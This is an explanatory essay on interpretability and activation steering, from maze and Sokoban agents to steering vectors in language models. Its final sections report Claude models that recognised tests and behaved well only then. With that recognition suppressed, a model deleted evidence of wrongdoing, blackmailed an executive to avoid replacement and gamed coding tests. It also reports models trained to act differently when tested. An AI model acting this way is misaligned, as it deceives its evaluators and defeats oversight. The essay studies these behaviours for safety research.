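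A follow-up project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, suggests that the misgeneralisation may come from particular channels that become unreliable in mazes unlike the training ones. If so, some trips to the corner may result from poor information about the cheese rather than a competing goal.

### Reading a plan and overwriting it

The maze studies reveal little about how the network gets from a target to a route. Researchers have learned much more about this from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. An agent design called DRC plays the game very well. It stores 32 numbers per layer for every square of the board, and runs its three layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game for simulating moves, yet it solves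 more levels when made to wait a few steps before starting, as though it were using the time to plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan using probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe used only the network's 32 activations for that square, but predicted far better than a probe given the same square of the board itself.

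When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows over the whole board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when they met an obstacle. They also became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps. In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that had another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three waiting steps to solve as many when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a route had to spread back along the corridor before it could affect the first move.

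To find out whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues overwrote them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. The edit was a simple addition,

g′ = g + w,

where g is the activations for one square and w is the direction that a probe had learned for one of its answers. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the direction of the first move to the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

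In the third layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 98.8% of the time and edits to a box's path 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. Box edits in the first layer had a smaller advantage, at 56.2% against 31.5%. These results are strong evidence that the arrows represent a plan the agent follows. However, Bush and colleagues changed only the agent's route and not its goal, since every successful run still ended with the boxes on their targets.

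Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on harder levels and found that the agent kept returning to its original goal. Editing a box's direction produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases, while at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. The gap arose partly because edits tended to fail when the new push would have got the box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. They also built a probe for which target would be filled next, which is closer to a goal than a single push is, but edits based on it had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time.

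### How the plan is built

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later gave a much fuller account of the same network's circuit in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels instead of using probes, and found that many represent the plan directly. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The weights between these channels build the plan roughly as follows.

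1. Boxes, targets and the agent itself activate the squares next to them, which starts a route at each.
2. Other weights extend each route by one square at a time, preferring to go straight on and turning only when they must.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase a dead end, so that an alternative can develop.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

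When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the plan, the agent solved 57.6% fewer levels, compared with 10.5% fewer when they wiped the other 37. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than editing with the earlier probe. Edits to the channels that pick out the next move worked about 99% of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that editing them is little more than choosing the move for the agent.

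The circuit suggests that the agent did not learn to prefer short routes, even though its training reward deducted 0.1 for every step. The plan channels do not represent a route's length, and short routes normally win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. On ordinary levels this agent would behave just like one that prefers short routes, so studying the circuit revealed a difference between the reward and the learned preference that testing alone could easily have missed.

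Understanding the circuit also helped the researchers improve the agent's skill. The agent failed on large zig-zag levels because the activations faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the largest zig-zag it could solve from 15×15 to 25×25, though larger factors could make the activations chaotic. The researchers still could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the agent switches between boxes, and tiny changes to a level sometimes altered the plan for no apparent reason.

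### "Just retarget the search"

If a network contains a planner, perhaps developers could keep it and replace its goal. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this to advanced AI systems. The proposal assumes that such a system develops a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given, and an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Developers with good enough interpretability tools would find both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

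This method is attractive because developers would set the goal directly instead of relying on training to instil it, though they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth thought they would probably have to express the goal in the system's own concepts and repeat the rewiring during training, and did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

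The main objection in the comments on the post was that efficient systems can't rely on much general search. One commenter pointed out that a strong chess program uses shortcuts to judge whether a move helps it win. If it were told to keep as many pawns as possible instead, the search would still run but the shortcuts would be useless. Another commenter argued that a model might compare only a few plans, so how it came up with them would matter most. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. People also take on new tasks all the time, which suggests that they have a search process that can be pointed at different things.

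The Sokoban agent comes closest to having the required planner. It can connect any box to any target on boards it has never seen, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar machinery in four other networks trained from different random weights. They regard the agent as an example of a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The two views are compatible if competition between fragments of routes counts as search. But the planner is specific to pushing boxes, since its weights encode what happens when a box moves one square. The experiments give no sign that it could serve another kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes away from the targets.

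The maze network fits the proposal less well. The researchers identified no planner in it, although they described their edit as "locally retargeting the search". The mouse's behaviour looks more like the result of two attractions whose strength varies with the surroundings, which is roughly what researchers who see drives as bundles of habits would expect. Changing one attraction would still leave the other influencing the mouse, as happened when it went to the corner instead of the edited location.

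Neither network has a goal representation that can be cleanly separated from the rest of the network. The maze network tracks the cheese in at least 11 channels and probably in other ways too. The Sokoban network receives the picture of the board at every layer on every pass, so an edit that moved a target would immediately conflict with that input. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be implicit in the weights that start a route at each target, rather than stored as an entry that someone could replace.

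The two experiments hardly test the assumption about human concepts, because cheese and targets are visible objects with positions on a grid. Researchers could recognise the cheese channels by comparing them with a picture of the maze. A user's intention has no position, so it would be much harder to tell whether a candidate feature represented what the user intends or, say, what the user will approve of.

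### A less tidy game

The post *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a direct attempt to retarget an agent in a richer setting. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many tasks in the game depend on other tasks, so a general ability to plan towards different goals would be useful.

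The researcher first trained probes to predict the agent's next step, such as which item it would gather or make. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game state, because the sensible next step is often obvious. Their accuracy was therefore no evidence that the agent represented its goals internally, and steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue different goals.

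A second method worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as rewards only for killing cows or making torches, while penalising large changes to the weights. Copying the 500 to 50,000 weights that changed most into the original agent made it do about as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher copied in the weights for two tasks at once, the agent generally pursued both.

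Ordinary training had already installed this goal, and the researcher found the relevant weights only by comparing the agent before and after that training, so the result does not show how to install a goal without training. The researcher interprets the weights as strengthening reflexes tied to particular tasks, and saw no sign of a common planner that could take an arbitrary goal. The researcher also suggests that giving agents arbitrary goals may be less of a problem when they are built on language models, because these models may have already learned about almost any goal a developer could want from their training text.

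## How reliably does pushing on an internal direction change a language model's behaviour?

A language model is trained on text about people pursuing almost every kind of goal, so its activations may already contain a direction for whatever trait a developer wants to change. To change the trait, steering adds or subtracts that direction while the model runs, as researchers did with the "cheese vector" in the maze network. Steering should therefore be a fairly direct test of whether knowing how a model represents a trait gives control over it.

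### Building a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants to make a flattering chatbot franker. The standard recipe has four steps.

1. The developer writes pairs of texts that differ only in the trait, such as a question about a weak poem followed once by a frank answer and once by a flattering one.
2. The developer runs the model on every text and saves the activations, h, at one layer.
3. The developer averages the activations for each group and subtracts: v = mean(h for frank texts) − mean(h for flattering texts).
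4. When the model later answers real users, the program replaces h at that layer with h + αv, and the remaining layers compute as usual. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards flattery.

The subtraction removes what the two groups share but keeps every difference, including accidental ones. If the frank answers in the sample happen to be shorter, v will partly encode brevity.

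Even a vector free of accidents can have side effects. Take v to have length 1, and measure how strongly a trait is present by the dot product of the activations with that trait's own direction. Suppose the direction for rudeness, u, also has length 1 and overlaps with v by 0.3, meaning that u·v = 0.3. Adding 4v raises the reading for frankness by 4, but it also changes the reading for rudeness:

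u·(h + 4v) = u·h + 4(u·v) = u·h + 1.2.

The developer could avoid raising the rudeness reading by adding v − 0.3u instead of v, which keeps 91% of the push towards frankness. But that requires knowing u, the rudeness direction, and a model probably has far more features than dimensions, so a direction at right angles to all the others almost certainly doesn't exist. The later layers determine whether an extra 1.2 on the rudeness reading makes the answers rude, so the developer has to test it.

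*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found such directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Researchers have also traced the refusal of harmful requests to a simple internal direction.

### When the push goes the wrong way

A steering vector's average effect can hide a lot of variation. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual inputs. In many of the datasets with this problem, this happened for almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer showing the desired behaviour was option A or option B. Some behaviours could not be steered at all.

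Braun and colleagues tried to find out why. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with 7 billion weights, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, its attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. For each behaviour they computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured the model's preference for the matching answer,

m = score(matching answer) − score(non-matching answer),

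where the scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The effect of steering is m with the vector minus m without it. This was positive on average but negative for about a third of the test questions. The share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst, where a developer could predict the direction of the effect no better than by tossing a coin.

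The researchers also built the contrasting prompts in seven ways, for example with or without instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour steered about equally well even though they often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This makes it hard to regard any one vector as *the* direction for the behaviour.

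Two measurements helped predict which behaviours would respond to steering. Steering worked better when the activation difference within each pair pointed the same way as the average difference, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector. Developers can check both before steering, which is a practical benefit of looking inside the model. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concluded that a fixed shift is often too simple to match the way a model represents a behaviour. If a model represents flattery about poems and flattery about business plans as different directions, steering along their average may work poorly for both.

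Other failures depend on the prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed attempts into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the task, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction before any steering. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the relevant concept for that prompt, in which case a stronger push may not help. Another 10–27% of failures occurred where the later layers were highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering there had almost no useful effect.

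### Steering against simply asking

A developer who wants different behaviour can also change the prompt or train the model further, so steering has to be compared with these alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison for 500 concepts on two models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

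3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which falls to zero if any of the three scores does. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores nothing, and so does an answer that mentions the bridge repeatedly and ignores the question. Each steering method could try 14 strengths on half of the instructions, and the researchers used the best one for the other half.

They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score below is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

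| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
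| Direction from a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the model best, and the standard method did much worse. The classifier's direction detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for making the model produce them. In Carlsmith's terms, good read access to a concept did not bring write access. ReFT-r1 came closest to combining detection and steering, but it trains the direction for its effect on the model's output, which makes it partly a form of fine-tuning.

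Steering also made the models somewhat less useful. For every method, stronger steering lowered the instruction score. The score for including the concept did not always keep rising with stronger steering, and in the earlier layers it eventually fell too.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were badly labelled. AxBench relied on automatically written descriptions of what each feature represents, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features in Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched each feature to the tag, such as "baseball", that users had attached to the posts where it was active. They then kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a strength for each feature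 separately. Features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

This partly rebuts AxBench. Once researchers better understood what the features represented, steering with them gave more control than the earlier scores suggested. But prompting still performed better, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

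They also point out that prompting is a demanding standard, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is the sensible way to get a poem about baseball. But an instruction works only if the model is disposed to follow it, and the worrying case is a model whose drives lead it to do something else. Steering does not depend on that disposition, so it could be useful even if it scored lower than prompting, provided that it worked consistently.

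### Can the steered model still do its job?

A test that asks for a concept in a short answer is weak evidence of how consistently steering works over a longer piece of work. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on tasks closer to real use and checked whether the model could still complete them. It compared several steering methods with prompting on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which have 8 or 9 billion weights. The tasks covered following instructions, deciding when to use software tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening the reasoning before an answer, and judging whether a computer-operating agent's action is safe.

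To test instruction following, the researchers ran each model on the same questions with and without an instruction to do one of five things: write in lowercase, write a single sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" They computed a direction from the difference between the two sets of runs and applied it to new questions without the instruction. Ordinary prompting succeeded 89.9–95.6% of the time, depending on the model, while the best steering method for each model succeeded 28.0–39.3% of the time.

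Writing in lowercase was among the easier targets. When the target was to end the answer with a fixed phrase, every steering method scored 0% on every model. One likely reason is that most of these methods apply the same push throughout the answer, which suits a property that every word can have, but a closing phrase has to appear once, at the right moment. Many drives also affect behaviour only at particular moments. A drive for the user's approval, for example, might matter at only a few points in a long task, such as when the model decides whether to report its own mistake.

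Steering reduced ability most clearly when it was used to shorten the model's reasoning. On Llama, the steering method that shortened reasoning most cut its length by 22.8% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt cut the length by 29.6% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%. On the other two models, steering hardly changed the length.

The results for mathematics were more favourable but erratic. The best steering method on each model raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on problems similar to those used to compute the vector. On harder competition problems, the same vectors sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On a contest of 30 problems, one method raised Qwen's score from three correct answers to eight but lowered Llama's from two to one.

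Steering did beat prompting on some tasks. In conversations where the model had to use tools over several turns, the best steering method scored higher than prompting on all three models, with 10.5% against 9.5% on Qwen, 7.0% against 4.7% on Llama and 1.2% against 1.0% on Gemma. Steering also beat prompting at judging safety on two of the three models. But these advantages were small, and the models mostly failed at these tasks. Even the best safety judgements were right only about half the time. No steering method was best on every task, so a developer could not rely on a single one. The three models are also much smaller than those leading companies now offer, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

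Interventions may work better when they are designed around a finding about a particular mechanism, whereas most of the methods in RealControlBench apply one general recipe to every behaviour. In *Mechanistic Control of Language Models*, Li (2025) argues that even an incomplete understanding of a model can help to control it, and presents four cases. In one, Li started from evidence that models pay less attention to their standing instructions as a conversation grows, and developed a way to make them follow those instructions for longer. The others involve editing a model's internal representation of the world, reducing false statements and improving planning in dialogue.

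### Two features for "green"

It is hard to choose which feature of a model to push, because features that seem to represent the same thing can affect its behaviour differently. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green". The two features were most active on similar texts and directly made similar words more likely. When the researchers suppressed Feature B, the model answered "Red", but suppressing Feature A changed nothing.

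To find out why, they looked at which later features each one feeds. They ranked these connections by the weights between the features, adjusted for how often the two are active together, so that rarely used connections would rank low. Feature B fed features for naming colours in various languages, including one that leads the model to say "green". Feature A fed features for writing the six-character hex codes that specify colours on web pages. The researchers then tested this by asking for the hex value of green while suppressing Feature A. The answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

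Goel and colleagues then put together 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and scored each ranking by

(position of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

so that 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average. With only the texts that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes brought the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections as well brought it to 0.355. In a group of five, that is an improvement from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4, where guessing would give 3.

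The usual descriptions of features were therefore almost useless for predicting their effects in these groups, which the researchers had chosen because their features were hard to tell apart. This is a serious problem for steering, since a developer looking for a flattery feature would normally start from such descriptions. Tracing part of the circuit helped, and it also identified the one "desperation" feature that changed a model's behaviour in a blackmail test. But the improvement was modest, ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

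### The right answer by the wrong route

Steering can work even when the model itself doesn't use the direction, just as Wang and Veitch's edits often worked at heads chosen at random. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. It examines a version of activation patching that copies only the component along one direction from one run to another. The argument is easiest to follow in a network with three hidden units.

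The network takes a number x, sets its three hidden units to (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results to get its output, 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Now run the network on x = 1, which gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit at all. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units:

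(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the researcher had patched the right unit. The first unit carried information about x, the second could affect the output, and the patch connected them through a route that the network never uses on its own.

The conditions for this are common in real models. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of what it computes have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues studied how this model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, who should be Mary. They trained a direction in one MLP to switch the model's answer to the other name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. The reduction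 was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. Patching the whole MLP did not reduce the preference at all.

Patching along a direction in the model's running total worked much better. It reversed the preference on average, and almost all of the effect remained after the same correction. Earlier work on the circuit had suggested that the relevant information passes through this point. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching a direction can locate a real mechanism, but that researchers need evidence beyond the change in output. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME's, so an edit could succeed by activating a dormant route. That would help explain why ROME works in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact.

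### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also flags correct directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If a researcher removes that part and patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count even this direction as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information across units, not as illusions.

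Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas they report about 85% for a direction they had found in another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components usually contribute to one answer and three with effects of this size could together change it.

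The reply does show that removing the ineffective part of a direction isn't enough to settle the question. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that rotating the hidden units of their small network would swap the roles of the "illusory" direction and the correct one. But a practical worry remains that the intervention may put the model into a state that ordinary inputs would never produce.

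Interventions on a model's activations often seem to push them outside their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this effect with three common kinds of intervention, including shifts along a mean difference. For example, suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre and so lies outside the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations. Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it misleads researchers if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the expected answer.

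To measure how often an intervention works through the wrong mechanism, researchers need to know the right one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to test whether a successful intervention had depended on them. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and the researchers trained a direction to change the pronoun. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the direction's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. On a grammar task, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share ranged from almost none to about three quarters.

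Measuring how far an intervention had moved the activations did not reveal whether it had succeeded through the wrong route. On the pronoun task, interventions that had done so tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. A better check was to force neurons in the later layers back into their normal range and measure how much of the effect disappeared.

Liu and Chen then applied this check to the same models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, including mean-difference shifts, depended on abnormal neuron activity. This is reassuring for ordinary steering, but the check does not detect every kind of wrong route. It caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.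 When the researchers prevented the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the grammar task depended on abnormal activity. This is suspicious, but they could not confirm that the model never otherwise uses the mechanism.

The danger therefore seems greatest when researchers train a direction to produce the result they want, as the more powerful steering methods do. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training may help. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes on a pronoun task that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it failed when training could not use the model's genuine signal.

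For some purposes, it doesn't matter which pathway steering acts through. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural activity may be fine if the claim is only that a direction is enough to control a behaviour. If a developer steers a chatbot away from flattery and then tests it on a million conversations, the results are evidence about conversations of that kind, whichever pathway is involved. But the developer might also want to claim that the chatbot will stay frank in untested situations because the steering acts on the part that produces flattery. That argument fails if the vector works by activating another pathway, since the original source of the flattery is still there and the pathway overriding it may not activate on a new kind of prompt.

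## Can developers find and suppress a motive in a frontier model?

Most of the vectors and features described so far came from small agents or from open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Companies also use these tools on frontier models, the most capable systems they have built. Before releasing a new version of Claude, Anthropic places it in simulated situations where it could do serious harm, and researchers examine its activations for the reasons behind its choices. Most of the success so far has been in finding out why a model acts as it does rather than in changing what it is disposed to do.

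### A model that recognised its tests

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its outputs often mentioned this. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get a perfect score and still be dangerous in ordinary use.

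Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to solve the problem by steering. They computed vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as real and another presenting it as fictional. They also selected sparse-autoencoder features with related meanings, including one for "fake or suspicious content". They then reran the tests while suppressing these directions. According to Nanda and colleagues, subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%.

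Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes one of the scenarios. The model plays an assistant at a company and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window lets the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused emphatically. When Anthropic suppressed a "testing versus conversation" vector, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so the model may have recognised one without saying so.

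The effect varied widely between tests. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, it always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Steering raised the rate of misbehaviour to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. On a set of prompts about financial crime, the model mentioned being tested 10% of the time and never misbehaved, however the researchers steered it. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some but not all of the model's good conduct.

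Nanda and colleagues use the case to argue that partial understanding is enough for useful work. Nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests or how this recognition influenced its choices. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite the effort the field had put into them. Nanda and colleagues don't count the project as interpretability, because the team used the activations mainly to control the model rather than explain it.

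The argument is persuasive for repairing a test, which was the researchers' aim. But they suppressed only the model's recognition of the test, and only while the test was running. They did not remove whatever disposed the model to delete the files once that recognition was gone. The suppression gave them a better measurement of the model's behaviour, which a developer could use to decide whether the model needed more training.

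### Could the steering have caused the misbehaviour?

The 8% figure is informative only if the vector changed the model's behaviour solely by making it stop noticing the test. Anthropic considered whether a vector might be an average of two directions, one for recognising a test and one for ethical behaviour. Pushing a model towards frankness can also change how rude it is. Similarly, subtracting a mixed vector would make the model notice fewer tests and also make it less ethical, and the researchers could wrongly blame the resulting bad behaviour on its failure to notice the test. Several checks address this possibility.

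- **The content of the vectors.** The contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activated the chosen features did not suggest that they stood for ethics. This makes a mixture less likely, but as the two features for "green" showed, such descriptions are a poor guide to what a feature does.
- **Random directions.** In a separate set of simulated conversations run by an auditing model, the strongest effects were well above those of random features suppressed with the same strength. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation for them, though a vector that was partly a direction for ethics would also pass this check.
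- **Behaviour without steering.** The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and asked whether the features' natural activity predicted which responses were misaligned. It did so better than chance, even among responses that never mentioned a test, but only weakly.
- **A known answer.** Tim Hua and colleagues trained models to act one way in tests and another way in deployment. In Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua reports that steering made these models show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have produced the test behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the difference, they knew what the right result was.

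Many vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. If researchers tried dozens and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour, they would favour vectors that also weaken the model's scruples. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend selecting a vector by how well it suppresses evaluation awareness, without considering the misalignment rate. They doubt that such a vector explains the Sonnet 4.5 result, while Anthropic considers this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

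The transcripts leave some room for doubt. When the steered model deleted the files, it did not reason about the deletion first, which was unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may simply have made it reason less well. In the simulated conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. In one, it ran a mine and treated the poisoning of nearby villages as an acceptable consequence of production.

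The steering experiments do not show why the model originally behaved well. Nanda and colleagues describe it as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic points out that the results can be explained without such a strategy, since noticing a test might only remind the model of its principles. The difference matters because a model that behaves well to deceive its testers is much more worrying than one that sometimes needs a reminder.

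The technique gave a different result on the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had stopped training on prompts resembling these tempting scenarios. Hua reports that steering again made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misalignment. Hua tentatively suggests that the new model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. Another possible explanation is that steering suppressed only what the model said about tests, while unspoken recognition of them still influenced its behavior. Hua wanted Anthropic to steer until the model no longer mentioned tests at all. A commenter replied that this might work by making the model less willing to state its suspicions, leaving the original problem in place and harder to see.

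Evaluation awareness persists in the later Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Desperation and blackmail

Suppressing evaluation awareness can uncover bad behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), a study of Sonnet 4.5, came closer to an explanation. It starts from the idea that a model trained to predict human writing needs to represent emotions, because desperate people and calm people act differently. When later training teaches the model to play an assistant, the model may use the same representations to work out what the assistant would do.

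The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They ran the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each emotion from its activations. To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, they used prompts that differed only in a number. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose approached a lethal level.

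They applied the vectors to a blackmail test. The model plays an email assistant called Alex and learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again when it considered how little time it had left and decided to threaten him.

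Steering showed that the link was causal. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail above 22%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. A developer therefore could not rely on suppressing negative emotions to improve this model's behaviour.

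The vectors had similar effects on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general solution could. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure and peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Adding this vector increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", it sometimes cheated just as much while its written reasoning remained composed, so someone reading the transcript would have seen no sign of the cause.

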